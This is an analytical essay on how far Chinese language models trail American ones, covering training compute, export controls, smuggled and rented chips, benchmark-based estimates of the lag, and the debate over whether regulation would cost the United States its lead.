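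Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further reduces the compute needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined how far this can go, using the reasoning model R1 from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8% on the science questions. The distilled models gained much of R1's ability at narrow tasks but less of its knowledge. The article cautiously estimated that a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could use distillation to make up for a several-fold gap, but probably not the full tenfold one.

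### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 damaged faith in the export controls more than any other Chinese model, but it was trained on chips that Nvidia could sell to China under the first version of the controls. The second version banned those sales in October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out.

R1, which was based on V3, followed in January 2025. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it resembled. R1's total is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By the calculation above, a fivefold deficit corresponds to a one-year lag, so R1 should have matched an American model from early 2022. But in early 2025 it was close behind OpenAI's best on some benchmarks, so the calculation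 was wrong by more than two years.

DeepSeek's success did not mean that it could do without advanced chips. The article called many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and a developer's final training run is only a small part of its spending. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow exports of these chips to China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* inferred from the same research that the companies had rented or smuggled them.

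### How fast training compute grew

Epoch AI published the most direct evidence on whether the gap was widening. It compared the ten largest training runs at each date in China with the ten largest in the rest of the world, mostly the United States, and kept only the language and multimodal models. From late 2021 to January 2025, training compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in the Chinese group and 4.8 a year in the other. At its own growth rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies that their runs were about eight times larger.

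Chinese developers took a year to increase their training compute 2.9-fold, and the others took about eight months, so China fell about four months further behind each year. Counting only the largest model in each group gives annual growth of 3.1-fold for China and 4.2-fold for the others, which means the lag grew by about two and a half months a year. An alternative way of fitting the trends gives 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold, so the lag grew by a little under two months a year. All three estimates support the claim that China was falling further behind in training compute.

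Epoch AI's estimates of training compute don't support the claim that export controls caused the slower growth in compute for Chinese models. In its preferred fit, the slower Chinese trend begins in October 2021, a year before the controls, when Chinese companies could still buy any chip. The fit allows only one change of pace in each trend, so it could have missed a second slowdown after 2022. Epoch AI also inferred the compute of eleven important models, including GPT-4o, from benchmark scores, though leaving these out made no noticeable difference. Its data may also cover Chinese models less well than others.

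*Keeping up with the GPTs* reported that by April 2026 the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", and guessed that the gap in overall compute had barely changed. Leading American and Chinese companies still had very unequal compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, though those two are small compared with Alibaba and ByteDance.

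The countries' total stocks of chips differ by similar proportions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the United States held about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists estimates from customs records of 72% and about 10% for the chips that reached each country since 2022, including those China made itself. Most use of these chips is not for training leading models, so a sevenfold difference in stock does not mean that the best American model was seven times larger.

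### Smuggled and rented chips

China's share would be smaller still if the controls had worked as intended. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records give some support for the smuggling estimate. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

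Renting chips abroad became important too. ChinaTalk estimated that in November 2026 these chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute. They made up a larger share, a third, of the compute fit for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones. That came to about 1.2 million H100s. In April the newsletter had put the share of all compute at more than a third, and Business Standard reported another think tank's estimate of a quarter by the end of 2026, so these estimates are also rough.

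BIS restricted Chinese companies' renting of computing power in 2026. BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that it would align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments, and the new rule took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. All sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to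 VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The first reports suggest that the rule will hurt some developers badly. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents most of its computing power abroad, and expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that capacity (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Business Times). Zhipu's next large model was also late, but one source attributed this partly to better American defences against distillation, which are unrelated to chips. Paul Triolo, who published a survey of China's generative AI rules in 2024, told VOA that Alibaba also depended heavily on foreign data centres, while other developers trained on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

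Those reports rely on unnamed people at companies with an interest in the outcome. The rule also may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had previously supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. ChinaTalk noted that the rule did not cover data centres inside the United States and doubted that the Commerce Department would enforce it. It expected the rule, if enforced, to add about six months to the American lead.

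### Did the controls widen the gap?

The case that export controls slowed Chinese developers rests mainly on the fact that they have paid smugglers and rented machines in Malaysia to get American chips, which they would not do if they could get equally good hardware at home. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported in November 2026 that the leading laboratories still used Nvidia chips for their flagship models, particularly in the demanding early stages of training, despite government pressure to buy Chinese ones. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Moonshot's warning about its release schedule also shows how quickly a shortage of compute slows progress.

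The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, concluded that the controls were working and should stay. It calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. In January BIS had loosened the controls and begun reviewing H200 licence applications case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

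Supporters of the opposite view argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive and pushed them towards domestic chips. Their best example is DeepSeek, which reduced the memory and computation its models needed and published its methods. *Keeping up with the GPTs* accepted that a shortage encourages laboratories to take technical risks that a richer competitor would avoid. But it also pointed out that experiments need compute, and that many of the most notable innovations had come from laboratories with a lot of it, such as OpenAI and Google. Richer laboratories can also copy the published methods of poorer ones, as the article noted, so efficiency gains that both sides share do not close the gap between them.

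The evidence on domestic chips is mixed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. This was largely because official Nvidia exports paused after Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The controls therefore created demand for Huawei's chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reported that Chinese chips were running popular models and beginning to train new ones.

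Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it could not get foreign memory. The 2028 figure combines two forecasts, that Nvidia would have eleven times as much usable high-speed memory and that it would get nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte. Export controls are part of the reason for the gap, since they cover memory and chipmaking equipment as well as chips. They may have brought Huawei customers that it cannot supply.

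Both views can be partly right, because they concern different periods. In 2023 the controls had hardly begun to work, and a developer like DeepSeek could do very well with the chips that remained legal. As those chips aged and training runs grew, the shortage became more serious, but smuggling and renting offset much of it. So it is hard to blame the controls for the lag that analysts described in 2023, and nobody can say how large the later gap would have been without them.

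DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips in late 2026. PanGu-α was the last prominent language model that a Chinese company trained entirely on Ascend before the controls, and its training stopped at a fifth of GPT-3's compute. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at the level of the leading Western developers.

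## What later measurements show

Nobody could check the "two to three years" estimate in 2023, because no measure placed models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI's index now does this for models released since early 2023, and several other groups have published estimates of the gap. These make it possible to test how far behind China was in 2023 and whether it was falling further behind.

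### How scores become months

Epoch AI calculates a model's ECI from whatever benchmark results are available for it, so it can compare models that share no benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Most other scores come with an uncertainty interval.

To calculate the lag from ECI scores, Epoch AI listed the models from each country that had that country's highest score when they were released. It dropped the earliest model on each list because its data start in January 2023 and those two were probably not the true leaders. For each day after that, it took the best Chinese score so far and calculated how long it had been since the best American score was no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal.

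From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

A lag counted like this grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. It therefore peaks just before such a release.

### Catching up with GPT-4

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8, with an interval of 118.6 to 130.4. The table lists each Chinese model that came closer to that score than any earlier Chinese model had.

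| Chinese model | Developer | Release | ECI | Distance from GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | 6 September 2023 | 100.2 | −25.6 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | late September 2023 | 111.8 | −13.9 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | 2 November 2023 | 117.3 | −8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | +3.5 |

DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.2 points below GPT-4, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. It came out just under 14 months after GPT-4, the maximum lag that Epoch AI reports. DeepSeek trained it with about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. If a match requires a higher score, the first Chinese model to qualify is Qwen2.5-72B, which came out 18 months after GPT-4.

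GPT-4's true score may be higher than its central estimate. If it is 130.4, the top of its interval, the first Chinese model clearly above it is DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of December 2024. That is a lag of 21 months. Epoch AI's tables put DeepSeek-V3 at 136.5 in one edition and 133.1 in a later one, both above 130.4.

If "two to three years", the most repeated estimate of 2023, was a forecast, a Chinese equal of GPT-4 should have appeared between March 2025 and March 2026. All three dates given for one are earlier. Even the lower end of the estimate was too long, by ten months on Epoch AI's own count and by more than two months on the count least favourable to China. Scharre's 18 months and Matsakis's one to two years were much closer. Smith's "months, not years" was slightly too short.

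The other reading of the estimate, that the best Chinese models of mid-2023 were about as good as American models of 2020 or 2021, is harder to test because the index does not go back that far. The Chinese models it scores from 2023 were also free to download, and closed chatbots such as Ernie Bot seem to be missing. MiniMax's chatbot had come close to ChatGPT on C-Eval, so leaving out such products probably makes China look weaker in 2023 than it was.

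### Was the gap widening in 2023?

The gap in months widened throughout the year after GPT-4 came out, because no Chinese model had reached GPT-4's level, but the gap in points shrank from 25.6 in early September 2023 to 8.5 in early November. Part of that drop comes from using Baichuan's small model for the September figure, when it was not the best model China had. Even so, it is hard to argue that Chinese models were getting worse relative to GPT-4 that autumn.

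Su Lian Jye, the analyst who said in December that the gap was widening, attributed this to GPT and Google's Gemini. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google released that month, has an ECI of 116.6, slightly below Yi-34B's. Google had announced a stronger version but had not yet released it. Su was right that China had no model equal to GPT-4, but Gemini was a poor example of the widening gap.

Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report* for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese scores on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and again a year later. The American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on competition mathematics. It fell from 31.6 to 3.7 on a programming test and from 13.5 to 8.1 on questions that include images. The gap on these tests was therefore large at the end of 2023 and narrowed quickly in 2024. Without scores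 from the start of 2023, the comparison can't show whether the gap had grown during that year.

MMLU scores make China look closer to catching up than it was. By late 2024 the best models answered nearly all of the MMLU questions that have sound answers, so neither country could lead by much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI's o1 was about six to ten points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 that December, depending on the edition of the index.

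Another way to look for a trend is to count the months until a Chinese model scored higher than each successive American model. The last two rows use a 2026 edition of the index, in which older scores differ slightly.

| American model | Release | ECI | Chinese model with a higher score | Release | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 116.6 | Yi-34B (117.3) | November 2023 | 11 |
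| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | September 2024 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.5 | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | September 2024 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | Qwen3 Coder (142.9) | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | April 2026 | 8 |

The lag was longer for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT, which gives some support to the claim that China was falling further behind in 2023. GPT-4 was a big step, and Chinese companies took a year and a half to pass it. The lag then shrank sharply in 2024, when American progress on the index was slow and Chinese companies were releasing a strong new model every few months. Since the end of 2024 it has been longer again, at seven to nine months.

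Measurement error could account for the differences between the last three rows. The leading American score has lately risen by about one point a month, and a typical interval extends about three points on either side of a model's score, so an error of that size would change a lag by about three months. The drop from 18 months to four is too large to explain this way, but the later rise could be partly noise.

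### The reception of DeepSeek's R1

Public opinion changed much later than the measurements. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that specialises in AI risk, describes the reaction when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment" for AI. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, a record for the US stock market. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

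The comparison of R1 with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, implied that Americans had been complacent, assuming they were comfortably ahead and no longer checking. That criticism applies to commentators who were still repeating the 2023 estimates, because DeepSeek had matched GPT-4 eight months before R1. Someone relying on estimates from the summer of 2023 would have expected that in March 2025 at the earliest. The criticism applies much less to the American laboratories, because OpenAI had raised the frontier by more than 16 points between GPT-4 and o1, mostly in the last months of 2024.

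R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, compared with 135.3 for o1-preview and 142.3 for the full o1, which was released only weeks before R1. DeepSeek had reproduced a major new method in about four months and published the resulting model for anyone to download. An updated R1 came within a point of o1 at the end of May, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which no Chinese model passed in the rest of 2025.

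DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $6 million alarmed investors as much as R1's scores did, at a time when American companies were spending tens of millions on a model. But the figure covered only a final training run. R1 was therefore good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could follow closely and work efficiently, but weak evidence that frontier models had become cheap. 80,000 Hours called people who said China had caught up "only half right", since Chinese models were still about six months behind almost two years later.

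### The gap in 2026

By 2026 almost nobody who measured the gap put it in years. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", less than half the "couple of years" that Raimondo had claimed in 2023. Estimates still range from almost nothing to nine months.

| Estimate from | When | Size of the gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
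| AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | user votes on the best models |
| CAISI | May 2026 | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, partly on private tests |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule | best downloadable and best closed models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | cyber tasks only |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | downloadable models and the frontier |
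| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | 3% | scores on LiveBench |
| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | about 6.5 months | dozens of tests |
| ChinaTalk | late 2026 | 6 to 7 months | best models of each country |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | up to 9 months | a forecast |

ChinaTalk's estimate comes from *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which also estimates what the lag would be if Chinese companies could not copy American work. The ChinaTalk figure is nearly the same as that of 80,000 Hours, and both agree with an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Estimates this similar may well rest on the same data, so they may not independently confirm one another.

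News outlets interpreted these numbers very differently. On 15 September 2026, the Associated Press ran *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) under a headline saying that China was closing the technology gap. Ten weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described Chinese companies as outgunned by every leading Western laboratory. Its nine-month figure is a projection that starts from Mozilla's three to six months and adds what might happen if the new limits on rented chips and American defences against distillation both work. The article gives no calculation for the increase.

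On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a wide range of benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests to the index, including one that measures how often a model invents facts, and Chinese models did worse on the new tests. Some of the drop in China's position therefore came from the change in tests.

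### Public tests and private ones

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new flagship. This evaluation best explains the disagreement. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

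CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with one ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with one difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI searched for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then stretched the scale so that 200 points triple a model's odds of success on any task.

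DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro, got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a given task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Opus 4.6 got 999, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, got 749. V4 Pro was therefore closer to GPT-5.4 mini than to GPT-5.5, although it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared prices.

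The results on individual benchmarks show where the two months turned into eight.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
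| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | translating programs between languages | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics tests, so the company's claim had some basis. But on the puzzles and on PortBench, whose questions are not public, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points and GPT-5.5 by more than 30.

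Developers can train towards public questions more easily than private ones, so this may be a larger case of the contamination that Scale AI's researchers found in school arithmetic. Epoch AI also warned that downloadable models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It thought this was probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

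Private questions are probably only part of the explanation. Even GPT-5.4 mini got at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly have separated DeepSeek from its rivals. The tests DeepSeek did badly on are much harder, and two of them require a long series of actions instead of one answer. A model that is merely weaker at long tasks would show the same pattern even if it had never trained on the test questions.

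CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so a finding that China is still well behind suits its parent department. To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's own GPQA score to check for errors. Its figures also agree with the lag in months measured on the ECI, where Chinese models passed GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after that model's release.

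### Why 3% and eight months can both be right

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, had calculated that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench. LiveBench ranks models by their scores on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The gap had been about 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May.

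DeepSeek lost 18.9 points and Anthropic 16.6, a gap of 2.3 points. If the leaders improved by only two or three points on the test in the past year, that gap puts DeepSeek about a year behind. Small gaps also matter more near the top of a scale, and DeepSeek lost about 14% more points than Anthropic. V4.1 Flash was the only recent Chinese model to rank sixth or higher, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift.

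The choice of test matters even more. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28% below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Newer American models account for some of the difference between 3% and 28%, but eight weeks of progress can't plausibly account for all of it. The AI Index's 2.7% is based on user votes, which tend to overrate weaker models, as SuperCLUE's did in 2023.

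Two groups can also use the same scores but count the lag from different dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was slightly better than GPT-5, so the lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5's release. But GPT-5's level was still roughly the best available until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Counted from that release, when the best available model surpassed Kimi K2.6's level, the lag is five months.

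Epoch AI reported a lag of only four months for the first five months of 2026. It counted from the last day on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best downloadable one. To judge this, it recalculated all the scores many times on random samples of its benchmark results, and treated the downloadable model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the downloadable model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

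Over the same period the average difference in score was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four, six and eight months are all fair estimates of the lag from the same data. The lag was a little longer than the three months that Epoch AI had found in a similar comparison for January 2023 to October 2025. That is consistent with another measure, the number of months between American models and the Chinese models that passed them, which has grown slightly since 2024. LiveBench results suggest the opposite.

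None of these measurements covers unreleased models. American laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI listed this as a reason why its estimate may be too low. GPT-4 is the clearest case from the period of the original verdict. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4's release but 21 months after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, though DeepSeek had presumably also finished its model some time before publishing it. Outsiders in 2023 could not have known how much of the American lead was in unreleased OpenAI models, and the 2026 estimates have the same limitation because they rely on public releases.

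## The argument that regulation would not hand China the lead

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote their assessment of Chinese language models largely to answer technology executives who warned against regulating AI.

### The warning

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the mildest version of the warning at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He said "a peril" of regulation was slowing American industry so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress". He was not against regulation. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter essay from Navigating AI Risks, pointed out that he had called it "critical" two months before the hearing.

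Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said that America had to move fastest, but he did not object to any particular rule. Eric Schmidt had suggested waiting "until something bad happens" and then working out how to regulate it. Marc Andreessen went furthest, writing in a June 2023 essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

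Altman's worry is easier to answer than Andreessen's, because it is enough to show that some useful rules would slow development only a little. Andreessen ranked a Chinese victory above every other danger from AI, so by his reasoning even a slightly higher chance of one could outweigh a rule's benefits.

Technology companies made this argument before ChatGPT. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that limiting American work in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple warned that antitrust bills would undermine American leadership in technology. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The companies have an interest in lighter rules, which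 is a reason to check their claim but doesn't make it false.

### The reply

Toner, Xiao and Ding did not set out their reply as a formal argument, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese language models are years behind American ones.
2. Chinese developers advance largely by reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so a slowdown elsewhere would probably slow them too.
3. Chinese developers already work under stricter rules than American ones, as well as under chip controls and a weak economy.
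4. Carefully designed rules need not obstruct innovation.
5. Fear of China is therefore no reason to put off regulating AI.

The argument is that if good rules do not slow American AI development, the United States can regulate however close China is. It adds that even if they do, China is too far behind and too dependent on American research to take the lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding made both points, writing that new rules "very well may not" slow American companies and that China did not look ready to surge ahead even if they did.

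They compared the fear of Chinese AI with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet forces. They added that AI companies, unlike social media companies, had asked for regulation. In their view the United States was more likely to fall behind in making rules, since China already had several sets and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act.

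Americans overestimated the Soviet Union when they feared bomber and missile gaps, and some overestimated China in 2021 when they took WuDao 2.0's parameter count at face value. But Americans have also underestimated rivals. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, surprised the CIA, which had thought 1953 the most likely date. The Cold War comparison is therefore a reason to check any estimate of China's strength, including estimates that China is weak.

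A bigger weakness is that Toner, Xiao and Ding did not say which rules they wanted. They asked for legislation to enforce the main principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks. A law based on those principles could require anything from a published report to a licence, and these requirements would slow developers by very different amounts.

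The newsletter Navigating AI Risks reached the same conclusion that year, more bluntly than Toner, Xiao and Ding. It argued that the American lead and the dangers of AI were both large enough to justify guardrails "even if it stifles innovation". It cited the investor Ian Hogarth, who thought chip sanctions made it unlikely that China could race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI, and the journalist Ezra Klein, who thought Beijing was willing to cripple general AI to concentrate on systems that served the state. If China did come close, the newsletter argued, Washington could respond quickly with export controls, investment restrictions or visa bans.

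Ding also answered the "What about China?" objection on the Center for Humane Technology podcast *The AI Race*, with the journalist Karen Hao. The producers later corrected his statement that the October 2022 chip controls applied only to military buyers, since exporters needed a licence for any buyer in China. The mistake had made China's position look stronger than it was, so the correction helped his case.

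### Do Chinese laboratories still face heavier rules?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk interview, that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. He said the system had since become a burden of testing and paperwork, but not "a hard no" on releases. Most of the staff time went on political and social content.

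This supports Toner, Xiao and Ding's premise for 2023 but not for later years, and by the summer of 2026 the comparison had partly reversed. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that on 12 June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, and that Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the American system a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". Washington had been alarmed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

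Sheehan also thought China's AI regulators were better prepared than Washington to deal with such a model, because they had already built a system for testing and registering models. Existing rules slow a country's companies, which was the only effect considered in the 2023 argument, but they also let the country respond to a new danger without improvising.

### How much do rules slow American companies?

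In November 2025, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* listed what the main safety proposals would require. The largest companies would have to publish the document that tells their models what they may and may not do, publish a safety policy, and not punish employees who report breaches of it. They would also have to test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help build biological weapons, and tell the government if they could. The post put the cost of such requirements at about 1 to 2%.

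If the full cost of regulation came out of training compute and reduced it by 2%, a developer would make up the loss in less than a week, assuming compute for leading models grows fivefold a year. The cost could be higher for a small company, or if testing took a long time. But a week's delay would not be decisive under any plausible estimate of China's position.

Navigating AI Risks had gone further, arguing that regulation can encourage invention. Its examples were car safety rules, which led to airbags and antilock brakes, and a 1974 law that made American card companies bear most fraud losses. The companies then used neural networks to detect suspicious payments, one of the technology's first commercial uses. These cases show that rules can steer research towards safety, but they don't show whether rules speed up or slow down the industry as a whole, which is what matters in a race.

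Some rules could lengthen the American lead. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. A foreign government that recruited one of them could have saved its own laboratories years of work. Security requirements would add some expense and inconvenience for model developers, but they would make such theft harder.

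Proposals that delay work, such as a licence before training, a long test before release, or the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others called for in 2023, would reduce the lead more than proposals that require a document. The effect of a delay depends on how big the lead is.

### The size of the lead, in a simple model

The following formula is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the starting lead. L is the American lead in months, s is the fraction by which rules slow American progress, T is the number of months the slowdown lasts, and d is the share of the slowdown that is passed on to China because its laboratories have less to copy. In T months, American laboratories make (1 − s)T months of progress at the old speed, while Chinese laboratories make (1 − sd)T. The American lead therefore shrinks by the difference:

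gap after T months = L − sT(1 − d)

The table assumes that rules slow American progress by a quarter for two years (s = 0.25, T = 24). A complete halt for six months would set progress back by the same amount, because sT is 6 in both cases.

| Lead at the start | Share passed on to China (d) | Lead after two years | Time until the lead is gone at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 18 months | 8 years |
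| 24 months | 0.5 | 21 months | 16 years |
| 14 months | 0 | 8 months | 4 years 8 months |
| 14 months | 0.5 | 11 months | 9 years 4 months |
| 7 months | 0 | 1 month | 2 years 4 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 4 months | 4 years 8 months |

The 24-month rows use the popular 2023 estimate of China's lag. The 14-month rows use the time Chinese developers actually took to match GPT-4, and the 7-month rows use Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag from 2023 to 2025.

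Rules that slow development only slightly would leave a lead in every row. A 2% slowdown for two years would shorten the lead by about half a month, which is less than the uncertainty in any measurement of the gap. Transparency, testing and whistleblower protection would therefore have been compatible with staying ahead even if China had been only four months behind in 2023, and they still are.

A six-month pause in 2023 would also have left the United States eight months ahead, even if China had not slowed at all. With a seven-month lead, the same pause would leave the United States one month ahead, and measurement error alone can be three months, so nobody would know which country was ahead. A large slowdown with no end date would erase a short lead unless China also slowed.

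The model simplifies by treating a lead as a distance that shrinks smoothly, although laboratories release language models in jumps. It also starts from a lag of seven months, which is how long ago the frontier was at China's current level. The time China would need to reach today's frontier could be longer or shorter, because it depends on the country's future supply of chips and talent, as the blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

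The most doubtful simplification is treating d as constant. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories could still learn from the models already released, so at first their progress would hardly change and d would be close to zero. As they caught up, they would run out of things to copy and d would rise. The gap would therefore shrink quickly at first and more slowly near the end, and Chinese laboratories would be more likely to reach the frontier than to pass it.

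### What fast-following is worth

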